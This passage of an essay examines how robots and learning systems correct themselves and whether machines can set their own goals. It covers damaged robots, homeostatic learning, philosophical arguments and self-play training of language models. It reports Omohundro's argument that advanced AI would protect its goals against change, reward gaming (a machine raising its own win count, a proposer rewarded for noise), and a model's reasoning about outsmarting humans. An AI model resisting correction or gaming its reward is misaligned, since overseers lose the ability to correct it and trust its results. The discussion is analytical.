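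*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) reduced the equipment to one ordinary camera, placed a metre from the arm. When a straight link was replaced with a bent one, the camera images no longer matched the network's predictions. The researchers then retrained the network with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images and measured how the prediction error fell. They present this as recovery without human intervention, but they started the retraining and chose the amount of data. The test measured whether the network could again predict the arm's shape, which does not show that the arm could work again.

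A legged robot comes closer to detecting damage and relearning to move by itself. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) used a single camera on the robot's body. One network predicts how the robot will move after each of 100 possible commands, and the robot carries out the one that best serves its task. Another network estimates the actual movement from the camera images, and a large difference between the two can trigger an alarm or start relearning. After the researchers fitted a broken hind leg, the robot veered to the right when it tried to walk forward. It then moved at random for about 30 minutes, collecting 7,000 steps of data, and the retrained network let it walk forward again.

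These robots need far more data than the 16 movements used in 2006. The 2006 program already had a simulator and only had to correct the lengths of some limbs after the damage. A neural network starts with fewer assumptions about the body, so it has more to relearn.

Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, get adaptation down to seconds by again leaving very little to learn. They work with a soft robotic wrist made of plastic lattices, which senses forces from the way the lattices deform. Cutting or melting a lattice makes these readings wrong. The researchers first recorded about six hours of data from intact and damaged lattices and used it to train a network. From this they derived 30 representative states of damage. After new damage, the program calculates the force that each state would imply and combines the results:

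force = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₃₀f₃₀

Adapting only requires finding the 30 weights that best fit some new readings, which is a quick calculation. A single lattice adapts in 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of collecting data. The whole wrist needs 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing. In one test, the wrist had to slide along a curved surface by touch. It stayed in contact for 85% of the path both before the damage and after adapting to it. Without adapting, the damaged wrist failed to finish.

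The method restores the wrist's ability to measure force but doesn't teach it new movements. Before the wrist can correct itself, someone has to provide correct forces to compare against. In the experiments these came from a separate sensor, though a robot might also get them by picking up an object of known weight.

Other developers try to prepare a single controller for many different bodies, so that a damaged body differs less from those it was prepared for. Avtges and colleagues cite a controller from Skild AI, which the company described in 2025 as an "omni-bodied robot brain". It adapts to broken legs in a four-legged robot, but they say it requires modelling thousands of states of damage. With this approach, people have to anticipate more of the damage, although they don't have to write a response for each case.

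### Self-correction towards a fixed aim

These robots are probably the clearest physical examples of a system correcting itself. No engineer wrote a gait for a six-legged robot with two legs missing, whereas the website manager chose from remedies that engineers had listed, such as starting another server. The correction is also tested in the physical world, because a bad gait leaves the robot on the floor even if its self-model predicted that it would walk. However, there is stronger evidence that these robots can recover from damage than that they can detect it. In most of these experiments, researchers damaged the robot and then ran the recovery program themselves, so they seldom tested whether it would start at the right time without false alarms.

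People set the aim in every case. Koos and colleagues define their robot's mission as going forward as fast as possible, whatever its damage. A person with a broken leg might stop walking or call for help, but this robot could do neither because it only searches among gaits. A fast gait that wore out the remaining legs would also count as a success. Like the warehouse robot that abandons its deliveries, this robot would need a second goal, such as keeping its own condition within safe limits.

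People also choose the measure, and the robots cannot assess whether it is the right one or detect what it leaves out. The gaits that T-Resilience found drifted 10 to 20 cm off course in three seconds, because the measure rewarded forward distance but not straightness. The researchers noticed this and planned to try other measures. They also found that a simpler search method sometimes produced gaits that made the camera software greatly overestimate the distance. T-Resilience mostly avoided such gaits because it uses the self-model to check the sensor, and a measurement far above the self-model's prediction counts against a gait as much as one far below it.

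The robot with the map revises one part of its success test. Its stopping rule depends on the best speed it still predicts it can reach, so it accepts a slower gait as the damage gets worse. With two legs missing, it accepted a gait of about 0.17 m/s, roughly half its speed when intact. No engineer had to write a lower target for that injury, as they would with an evolution requirement. But the designers fixed the 90% rule and the use of speed as the score, and the search needs a fixed score of some kind to compare gaits.

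## Machines that act on needs of their own, and the argument that AI has none

A robot could avoid wearing itself out by keeping quantities such as charge, temperature and wear within limits. Living things constantly regulate themselves in this way, which biologists call homeostasis. A machine that recharges when its battery is low seems to act on a need of its own, since nobody has to tell it when to recharge. Some theorists reply that the need is the designer's, and that no existing AI has goals of its own.

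### Two machines from the 1940s

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed a machine called the homeostat in March 1948. It had four units built from Royal Air Force bomb-control equipment, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit's output current depended on how far its magnet had turned from the centre, and these currents pushed the other magnets. With some settings of the connections, a magnet that Ashby displaced swung back to the centre, but with others each push produced a larger push in return until the magnets reached the end of their range.

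Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain*, a web summary of Ashby's account, describes how he gave the machine a way to recover from such runaways. When a magnet turned more than about 45° from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 positions. Each position gave a connection a different strength or direction, using values from a table of random numbers. The switch kept moving until the magnet came back into range. Four switches with 25 positions each allow 25⁴ = 390,625 arrangements.

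In one test, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, which made a stable unit unstable, and the first new switch position happened to restore its stability. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three positions that failed before it reached one that worked. In another test, he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they could only move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine became unstable and changed its connections until it was stable again. It lost its stability when he removed the fibre, so the new arrangement depended on it.

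The homeostat has no model of what went wrong, so it repairs itself by trial and error. If one setting in four works, a unit needs four tries on average. If ten units must all have a working setting at the same moment, the average rises to 4¹⁰, or about a million. The walking robots that recover in eight trials can do so because they start with promising gaits already found in simulation. Ashby remarked that an ordinary autopilot with its controls connected backwards would make every roll worse, whereas a homeostat would try other connections until the plane flew level. This would work only if the homeostat found the right connections before the plane crashed.

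In 1948 and 1949, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots in Bristol, known as tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor and two valves, glass tubes that amplified signals. A tortoise drove towards moderate light and turned away from very bright light. Its charger was in a hutch lit by a bright lamp. While the battery was full, the lamp repelled the tortoise at the entrance. As the battery ran down, the amplifier became less sensitive, so the lamp registered as moderate and the tortoise drove in. The charger disconnected the tortoise's motors until the battery was full, and then the lamp repelled it again.

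Nothing in the tortoise represents a battery or a charger. Walter arranged for falling voltage to have the side effect of drawing the tortoise to the lamp in its hutch, and the lamp would have attracted it just as well without a charger there. Yet the tortoise's need is more clearly its own than the homeostat's, because a tortoise that doesn't reach its charger stops working. A magnet at 60° does the homeostat no harm, and it counts as out of range only because Ashby put the limit there.

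### Reward as a fall in drive

Walter had to design the link between low voltage and the hutch. A learning machine could discover what restores its battery if something rewards it for doing so. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a theory of how animals learn to meet their physical needs. Reinforcement learning normally takes the reward as given, but in their theory it comes from the animal's internal state.

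Each regulated quantity has a set point, its ideal value. The drive D measures how far the quantities h₁, h₂ and so on are from their set points h₁*, h₂* and so on:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it brings about:

reward = D before − D after

The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises. Keramati and Gutkin find that the theory fits animal behaviour when n > m > 1, so n = 4 and m = 2 are suitable values for an example.

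A robot might have a set point of 80% charge, with any shortfall measured in steps of ten percentage points. Because it regulates only one quantity, its drive is the shortfall squared. At 50% charge the shortfall is 3 and the drive is 9. Charging to 60% lowers the drive to 4, which gives a reward of 5. Going from 70% to 80% gives a reward of only 1, and continuing to 90% gives a reward of -1 because the robot has passed its set point. If the designers also award 2 points for each delivery, a robot that looks only one step ahead would keep delivering at 70% and go to the charger at 50%, though nobody wrote a rule about when to recharge.

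A second need makes charging less rewarding. If the motor is also three steps too hot, the drive at 50% charge is √(3⁴ + 3⁴), or about 12.7. Charging to 60% lowers it to √(2⁴ + 3⁴), or about 9.8, so the reward for the same visit to the charger is 2.9 instead of 5. Keramati and Gutkin include this effect because in animals, too, one strong need makes it less rewarding to satisfy another.

The theory only works if later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Say that each step into the future multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Adding up the rewards over time then gives:

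total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The robot cannot change its starting drive D₀, so it earns the most reward by keeping its later drives small. Seeking reward and keeping the body stable are therefore the same task, which is the paper's main mathematical result. If γ were 1, rises and falls in drive along the way would cancel out, and only the starting and final drives would matter. A robot at 50% charge could run down to 10%, where its drive is 49, and then recharge to 70%, where its drive is 1. It would lose 40 and then gain 48, for a total of 8, the same as if it had charged straight to 70%. With γ at 0.9, charging straight to 70% still earns 8, but the detour earns −40 + 0.9 × 48 = 3.2.

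The method can also produce action before anything has gone wrong. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received the same warning signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Simulated animals that learned from falls in drive acquired the same response. A robot could learn to charge fully before a long delivery in the same way. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) combines the method with deep neural networks to model eating over long periods.

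Homeostatic reinforcement learning lets a machine work out its own instrumental goals, such as reaching the charger by noon. It doesn't let the machine choose its set points, or the 2 points it earns for a delivery and weighs against them. The success test can also give wrong results. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal estimates from taste how much a food will reduce its drive, and that wrong estimates may explain why very tasty food leads to overeating. A robot with a faulty gauge could likewise collect reward for charge it never received.

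### Robots with more to lose

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that are easier to damage, although engineers usually make robots as tough as they can. They suggested soft materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot could detect threats to its body and learn to avoid them. They argued that a machine whose continued working is at risk would have a basis for treating events as good or bad for itself, and that something like feeling might develop from this. They had no such robot to test. The soft wrist that adapts to cuts within about a minute can recover from damage, but nothing in its program makes it avoid being cut.

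In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis includes such needs in a general design for agents. He separates an agent's goals from its operating conditions, the internal states it must maintain to pursue any goal. For a self-driving car, these include enough charge, working brakes and a reasonably current map. When a condition fails, the agent draws up a set of goals that could each restore it. Sifakis calls this set a meta-goal. If the battery is low, for example, the goals might be to recharge at station A, recharge at station B or have the battery replaced. The agent discards any that are impossible or forbidden and picks the most useful of the rest.

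Sifakis applies the same scheme to a more surprising need, the need to be trusted. He imagines a factory delivery robot that develops a sensor fault and leaves several packages in the wrong places. The other machines and the human supervisors stop trusting it. The robot detects that it no longer meets one of its operating conditions, which is that others accept its deliveries as reliable. It could respond much as a human employee might, by asking for a check of its sensors, offering to make some test deliveries, or requesting that a person verify its work for a while.

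The robot in this story does more for itself than the warehouse robot with a fixed rule for slipping wheels, but how much more depends on where the conditions and meta-goals come from. Sifakis lets designers store the meta-goals in advance, write rules that produce them, or have the agent learn them. In each case the agent checks conditions already listed in its knowledge base. The design is theoretical, and his paper reports no experiment with it. He also thinks most existing agents are designed to respond only to the outside world and not to look after their own condition.

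These needs are also instrumental. Sifakis's car needs a charged battery to carry passengers, and if that mission ended, nothing in its design would require it to recharge.

### Jaeger's argument from self-manufacture

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, holds that every algorithm depends in this way on somebody else's purposes. His argument runs as follows:

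1. A system can set its own goals only if it has goals that originate in its own organisation.
2. Organisms have such goals because they continually make themselves. Their first goal is to go on doing so, and their other goals arise from it.
3. Algorithms don't make themselves. People supply their instructions, objectives, data and computing environment.
4. Therefore no algorithm sets its own goals, and this includes the most capable language model.

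A single cell illustrates the second step. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the right chemical surroundings, which the cell maintains by controlling what passes through its membrane. The membrane and its pumps are made of those same fats and proteins. Each part of the process depends on the others, and if the cycle stops, the cell dies. Jaeger therefore thinks that staying alive is the cell's own goal, which "nobody told it" to pursue. A bacterium that swims towards food serves this goal without needing thoughts or intentions.

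In the third step, Jaeger grants that software may choose among tasks without a person's direct involvement, but argues that it does so on behalf of whoever built or uses it. On his account, a language model's task is to complete text, however large the model is. He also accepts that a program could simulate a self-making system, and mathematicians have long known of simple grid-based programs whose patterns reproduce themselves. But he argues that this wouldn't be enough. Current AI methods don't use this kind of organisation, and a simulation leaves out how a cell builds the machinery that reads its own genes, since no program builds the chip it runs on.

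The homeostat does not contradict Jaeger's argument, because Ashby chose the centre position as its goal and the machine would exist just as securely with its magnets anywhere else. The tortoise is a harder case, since it acts to keep itself running. Jaeger could answer that a cell does more than this, because it keeps itself in existence. The tortoise cannot replace its valves and motors, which Walter made. It also stays intact with a flat battery until someone charges it, while a cell that stops its metabolism falls apart. Man and Damasio's robot would have more at stake than the tortoise, but it would not meet Jaeger's condition either unless it could also rebuild its body.

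It is much less clear that self-manufacture determines whether a system can set requirements. A robot tortoise that printed and fitted its own spare parts would be closer to a cell, but no better at noticing a wet floor or deciding whom to warn. A bacterium makes itself completely, yet never sets a goal much beyond finding food and avoiding poison. Jaeger has described one source of goals that nobody assigned, but the argument depends on it being the only source. He reaches that conclusion mostly by including self-manufacture in his definition of an agent.

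One reply to Jaeger is that organisms didn't choose their drives either. Natural selection gave rats hunger, much as Walter gave the tortoise its attraction to the hutch. If goals that come from outside don't count as a system's own, then rats have no goals of their own. Jaeger accepts that evolution shapes much of what organisms do. He can respond that evolution is not an agent with purposes, so a rat's hunger serves nobody else, and that the rat's own body produces and maintains the hunger from moment to moment.

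This response allows the rat to have goals of its own, but it weakens the claim that machines lack them because their goals come from outside. Suppose chemists designed a living cell from scratch and chose which foods would attract it. Jaeger would presumably say that it had its own goals, since it would make itself like any other cell. He also predicts that general intelligence, if anyone creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory. Now suppose that blind selection among random circuits produced a working tortoise. He would still deny that it had goals of its own, although no designer had chosen any. In both cases his verdict depends on whether the thing makes itself, not on who chose its goals.

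Training rewards a language model for predicting text and then for giving answers that people prefer, but it doesn't follow that every goal the model pursues in use is a version of "complete this text". Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, yet people use contraception and play chess. Language-model agents left without a task do settle on projects, though Jaeger could say that these tendencies came from their training data. His argument gives good reason to doubt that any current AI pursues its own survival as a cell does. It doesn't show that a person must already have stated every goal such a system acts on, as the narrower version of Lovelace's objection claimed.

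### Whether a system would change its final goal

Even a system with goals of its own might never revise them. The goals of simple machines are easy to change from outside. Ashby imagined a machine that seeks bright places. Putting a red filter in front of its sensor makes it seek red places, and a green filter makes it seek green ones. The machine does not resist because it cannot predict the effects of a new filter. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) argues that a machine that could make such predictions would protect its goals.

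His argument treats a change of goal as one more action, which the system evaluates by the goal it has now. That goal takes the form of a utility function U, a score for every possible outcome. The system would then replace U with a new function V only if

expected U after switching to V > expected U after keeping U

Suppose the warehouse robot could swap its delivery goal for one of keeping the aisles dry, and that it predicts these results:

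| Choice | Parcels delivered per day | Hours of dry aisles per day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the delivery goal | 100 | 10 |
| Switch to dry aisles | 20 | 23 |

Its current goal counts only parcels, so switching looks like a loss of 80 parcels, with no credit for the 13 extra hours of dry aisles. Omohundro illustrates this with an agent that loves books and could acquire the goal of burning them. Such an agent would protect its utility function, and before modifying itself it would try to understand its own workings to avoid changing its goals by accident.

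Omohundro allows three exceptions. A strange utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the system for having a stored utility function of zero. A system short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The most realistic exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is a commitment that deters enemies. A system that rewrote itself to value retaliation, and could prove that it had, might never need to retaliate. In all three cases, the change serves the old utility function, so the system is still pursuing its old purpose when it decides. It may acquire a new purpose afterwards, since the system rewritten to deter enemies does value retaliation.

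*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper on which Omohundro based the lecture, describes such drives as tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. He expects them in sufficiently advanced systems that predict the results of their own modifications and have something close to a consistent utility function. The homeostat makes no such predictions and has no such function, and the website managers and walking robots don't consider changes to their scores. Their goals stay fixed because nothing in their programs can alter them.

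His argument also assumes that the system's goal is about outcomes in the world. A chess machine might keep a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can stop playing and raise the number directly. Omohundro thinks designers avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what they want to happen. But a machine can often measure only a stand-in for what its designers want, as with the robot that couldn't see inside a parcel.

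In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig disputes the conclusion that rational systems keep their final goals. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance towards a fixed goal. Totschnig uses "full autonomy" to mean choosing the goal itself, which is closer to Kant's meaning. He claims only that an AI could have full autonomy in principle, not that anyone can build one now.

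He starts with two objections to Omohundro's view that he considers inconclusive. The first is that humans sometimes change their ultimate aims, as when a political campaigner gives up the cause to look after a family. Defenders can reply that such a person had competing impulses and never one final goal. The second is that it seems intelligent to reconsider one's goals, and mad to turn the world into paper clips because of an old instruction. But this may be true only of human minds, and an artificial mind needn't be the same.

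Totschnig's own objection is that a goal cannot stay separate from what a system believes about the world, because those beliefs determine what the goal means. He takes an example from another philosopher, Steve Petersen, about an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. If it used up all the paper and all the people, it is unclear whether the bent pieces of wire would still be paper clips. Precise technical language would only postpone the problem. The definition of a metre, for instance, relies on light, a vacuum and the second, and a new physical theory could change how a system understands any of them.

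Totschnig then argues that a system's beliefs also determine whether it accepts the goal its makers gave it. A general intelligence would understand that goals must be justified by some value, so it would ask what justifies its own goal and drop the goal if it found no answer. He thinks this holds whether values come from the world, reason, evolution or the system's own will.

Totschnig's point about meaning is convincing, but it proves less than he claims. A delivery robot that learns that vases crack at 1.5 g, and stops counting deliveries that reach 1.5 g as undamaged, interprets its goal more accurately. Totschnig would count a large enough reinterpretation as full autonomy, because nobody could have predicted where it would lead. Unpredictability seems a poor test of autonomy, because a chess program's goal is still to win even when it makes moves its programmers could not have predicted.

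The point about justification assumes what it needs to prove. A system could know, and fluently explain, that its makers had no good reason for its goal without acting any differently. The lack of a reason would change its behavior only if it were already disposed to act on justified goals alone. In that case, the values it uses to judge justification function as a final goal, and Omohundro's argument applies to them too.

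Still, Omohundro's conclusion depends on the AI being an agent that always maximises its expected utility. Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, describes this as a popular way of framing AI. A system without a single consistent utility function has no fixed standard by which to reject every change, so its goals might shift because one tendency happened to outweigh another. Defenders attribute this kind of change to messy human minds, and it would hardly amount to the system correcting itself.

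### What would make a new goal a correction

When the warehouse robot lowers its speed on a wet floor, we can judge the new specification by the robot's requirement. The change is a correction because the parcels again arrive undamaged. If the robot changes the requirement itself, it needs a standard other than the old requirement or the new one. In the table above, switching to dry aisles is a mistake by the old requirement, because it loses 80 parcels a day, but an improvement by the new one, because it gains 13 hours of dry aisles. The new requirement can't settle the matter, since a new requirement will nearly always look good by its own measure.

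A goal that people supplied could be judged against the need that led them to supply it. Totschnig discusses instructions written in the terms of an abandoned theory, such as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. Someone told to remove the phlogiston from a roof beam could report that this is impossible, or they could ask what the writer would have wanted with modern knowledge and treat the wood so that it resists fire. Treating the wood corrects the instruction, and a building inspector could check the result. But this correction follows the writer's purpose more closely, so it is not an example of a system giving itself a new purpose.

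A machine might instead judge its goals by its own survival, as Jaeger thinks organisms ultimately do. In a lecture on Ashby's ideas, Di Paolo (2006) defines adaptive behaviour as behaviour that helps keep an organism's essential variables within the limits it can survive. This standard comes from the organism's own condition, and evolution has tested it for a very long time. It would be a poor guide for a robot built to do a job, because the warehouse robot could meet it by staying fully charged in a dry corner and never moving a parcel.

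## Learning systems that generate their own training problems

A robot whose only standard is its own survival has no reason to explore. Researchers have tried to give machines a reason by adapting intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology for doing something because it is enjoyable in itself. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) describes how this kind of motivation leads organisms to explore and play without explicit rewards. In a machine, it is a built-in reward for learning, novelty or surprise that doesn't depend on any particular task. A machine with such a reward can choose its own activities, and some language models now use a related method to write their own training problems.

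### Surprise and learning progress

The simplest version rewards a learner whenever its predictions are wrong, since a wrong prediction suggests there is something left to learn. But a robot facing a television that shows random static could collect this reward forever, because it can never predict the next picture. Rewarding novelty has the same fault, because no two pictures of static are alike.

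Learning progress avoids this by rewarding a fall in the error instead of the error itself:

learning progress = average error over earlier attempts − average error over the latest attempts

Suppose the robot compares its last ten attempts at each of three activities with the ten before them:

| Activity | Earlier error | Latest error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a light switch (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
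| Pushing a ball (learnable) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Watching static (random) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for surprise would choose the static, but one rewarded for learning progress would choose the ball. Once it can predict the ball about as well as it ever will, it stops earning reward and moves on. It also needs to choose some activities at random, because an activity that is too hard now shows no progress, and the robot can find out that it has become learnable only by trying it again.

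Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner tested this idea on a Sony robot dog in the Playground Experiment, published in 2007. The robot sat on a baby's play mat with toys around it. It could turn its head, swipe with a front leg, and crouch to bite. As *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains, the robot learned to predict the effects of its actions and usually chose activities where it expected its predictions to improve most.

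After a short period of random movement, the robot practised one type of movement at a time, mostly without facing anything it could affect. Next it directed its movements at the objects, often choosing an unsuitable one, such as biting at something it couldn't bite. Finally it concentrated on biting the toy that fitted in its mouth and swiping at the one that would swing. This order came from the learning-progress rule and the movements, sensors and toys that the researchers had chosen; nobody programmed it.

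### Agents that practise their own goals

Unlike the robot dog, which chose only what to learn about, an autotelic agent chooses a result to bring about. The name comes from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". In a 2022 survey of such agents, Colas and colleagues describe a goal as a compact description that the agent can feed into its decision-making, together with a function that tests whether the agent has achieved the goal.

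For a robot arm with a block, the description might be a pair of coordinates on the table. The test might give a reward of 1 if the block ends up within 5 cm of that point, and 0 otherwise. The agent picks a point, tries to move the block there, checks the distance and learns from the result. It can pick points at random, or favour those where its success rate is rising or where it succeeds about half the time. It can also learn from a failed attempt by treating it as a successful example of reaching the point where the block ended up.

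Such an agent may practise thousands of goals that nobody listed, but every goal is a position of a block. It cannot aim to keep the block unscratched, because its goals contain no information about scratches. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) point out that designers of reinforcement learning systems usually fix both the reward and the description of the world in advance. They argue that people's descriptions of the world depend on their goals. Someone walking to a park can treat all the routes as equivalent until they want coffee, and then they need to distinguish the routes that pass a café. An agent that could change its own description in this way would have a much wider choice of goals.

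Language offers a wider choice too, since a model can put almost any problem into words. The harder part is checking the answers.

### A model that writes and solves programming problems

Developers often train language models on problems with known answers, rewarding the model when its answer matches. People normally collect both the problems and the answers. *LongZero* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce this work. Some methods need no collected answers and derive the reward from the model's own votes or confidence. Others need no collected problems either.

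Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed both. One language model takes turns as proposer and solver, and all of its problems are about short Python programs. Suppose the proposer writes a program that reverses a list and doubles each number, along with the input [1, 2, 3]. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns [6, 4, 2]. The system can hide any one part of this set:

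- The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- The solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that would produce it. Any input that works is correct.
- The solver sees a short message and half of a set of inputs and outputs, and writes a program that must also work on the hidden half.

The interpreter therefore supplies the correct answers and marks the solver's attempts. Before accepting a problem, the system checks that the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output when run twice.

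The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds:

proposer's reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

With eight attempts, a problem that the solver always or never solves gets no reward. One that it solves four times gets 0.5, and one that it solves only once gets 0.875. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the solver can still occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours problems of moderate difficulty.

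They also describe the model as proposing tasks that maximise its learning progress, but the formula measures how hard a problem is now, not whether the solver is improving. The proposer can therefore be rewarded for random noise. If a program returned heads or tails at random, the solver would guess right about half the time however long it trained, and the proposer would keep receiving a reward of about 0.5. Running each program twice to check that the outputs match is only a partial defence, because two coin flips match half the time.

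The researchers tested the method mainly on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small, openly available model. For each version, the table compares the resulting model with the best rival trained from the same version on problems that people had collected. The scores are averages over standard coding and mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Training problems | Coding | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
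| General version | No further training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General version | 57,000 collected by people | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| General version | Its own | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Coding version | No further training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coding version | 22,000 collected by people | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Coding version | Its own | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their method beats the previous best model by 1.8 points (50.4 against 48.6), but the two models started from different versions, one general and one for coding. When both started from the general version, training on problems that people had collected worked better. It also worked better for Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, which gained 4.5 points from those problems and 3.2 from its own. Still, practice on self-made programming puzzles raised the coding version's mathematics score by 15 points. Larger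 models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

"Zero" refers only to the new training problems, because the starting models had already learned from a great deal of human writing and code. They apparently already had most of the ability to invent useful problems, which may be why training the proposer mattered so little. When the researchers rewarded only the solver and left the proposer's role untrained, the general version's average fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the earlier problems that the proposer sees as examples had a larger effect, reducing the average to 43.8.

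Several attempts to improve the problems failed. The researchers asked the model for programs that built on earlier ones, expecting the difficulty to increase, but it often returned the earlier program's result unchanged, which met the instruction without making the problem harder. Extra rewards for complicated or varied programs made no clear difference. Deleting comments from the programs so they wouldn't give away hints made performance much worse, perhaps because some problems were impossible to solve without the hints.

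The Llama model also produced reasoning about a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. They don't report that the model acted on the plan, and the proposer's instructions to challenge a "test subject" may explain the language, so the reasoning is weak evidence that the model had acquired such an aim.

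### When the model marks its own answers

Most problems don't come with an interpreter that can compute the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a majority vote. They start with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, which the system treats as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with the label, the Challenger's reward is:

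reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The reward peaks at 1 when half the answers agree, then falls to 0.6 when seven out of ten agree and to 0 when they all do. The system subtracts a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. It then generates 8,000 questions, keeps those on which between three and seven answers agree, and trains the Solver to give the majority answer. The next round starts with the improved Solver. Some robots use a similar rule to choose which physical tasks to practise.

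The vote can give both models a misleading training signal. Consider the question "How many whole numbers are there between 1 and 10?" If six of the Solver's answers are 8 and four are 10, the Challenger receives a reward of 0.8, even though the answers differ because the question is ambiguous, not because the mathematics is hard. The vote can also settle on a wrong answer to a clear question. Training then makes the Solver more likely to repeat that answer, so its answers agree more and the question looks easier.

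R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by 6.5 points in three rounds. In the researchers' comparison, it also scored higher in mathematics than Absolute Zero on all four models they tested. Training the Challenger mattered more in R-Zero than training the proposer did in Absolute Zero. After one round, the Solver scored 3.7 points higher than one that had practised on an untrained Challenger's questions. But the fourth round undid part of the gain. The researchers checked the labels with two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, in separate tests.

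| Round | Average maths score | Labels correct according to GPT-4o | Labels correct according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

The two judges' percentages differ, and neither judge is always right, but both series fall steeply. One reason is that the questions get harder. According to GPT-4o, the Solver from the first round answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. As the Challenger gets better at finding the limits of the Solver's ability, the Solver's vote becomes less reliable.

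Bad labels probably don't fully explain the decline. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving slightly when only about half its labels were correct, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety and amplify its biases. In another test, a single model played both roles. Its labels were less accurate from the first round, and its score fell in every round after that. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its labels come from running the programs, so the model's overconfidence cannot corrupt them.

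### Attempts to prevent the decline

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round, and they date the start of the decline to the ninth. Four commonly used warning signs, including the variety of the model's output, fluctuated without revealing the decline.

The researchers propose measuring how much new material each round contains. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round and measure how hard it finds the next round's text to predict:

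information gain = average difficulty of predicting the new round − average difficulty of predicting the previous round

For instance, if the average difficulty is 1.2 for the previous round and 1.5 for the new one, the gain is 0.3. In the 15-round experiment, the gain reached zero in the third round and accuracy peaked in the fourth. The ATRI system stops training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

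ATRI also gives more weight to questions and answers that are hard to predict. This partly brings back the problem with static, since random characters are also hard to predict. ATRI limits the risk by using the score only to scale the usual training signal, so the reward for a question still depends on its difficulty. The stopping rule can end training before much damage occurs, but it cannot identify which labels are wrong.

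*J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves along with the Challenger and the Solver. A better internal judge might postpone the decline, but a judge that learns inside the same loop could also pick up the other models' mistakes.

Other projects keep a source of information outside the model. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions that a solver must answer by searching, and both rely on an external search environment. In *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026), a model writes tasks in ordinary language and a program checks the solutions. The same check provides the reward for both the model that sets the tasks and the one that solves them.

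The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes research that reaches a similar conclusion, that self-play normally collapses unless the system controls what enters its training data and ties its rewards to something real. R-Zero controls its data by discarding questions on which the Solver's answers agree too much or too little, but its rewards depend only on the Solver's own answers.

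An outside check is easiest to provide for code and hardest for tasks with no clear right answer. Huang and colleagues say R-Zero would therefore be difficult to apply to creative writing or dialogue. *G-Zero* (2026) nevertheless attempts self-play on open-ended tasks.

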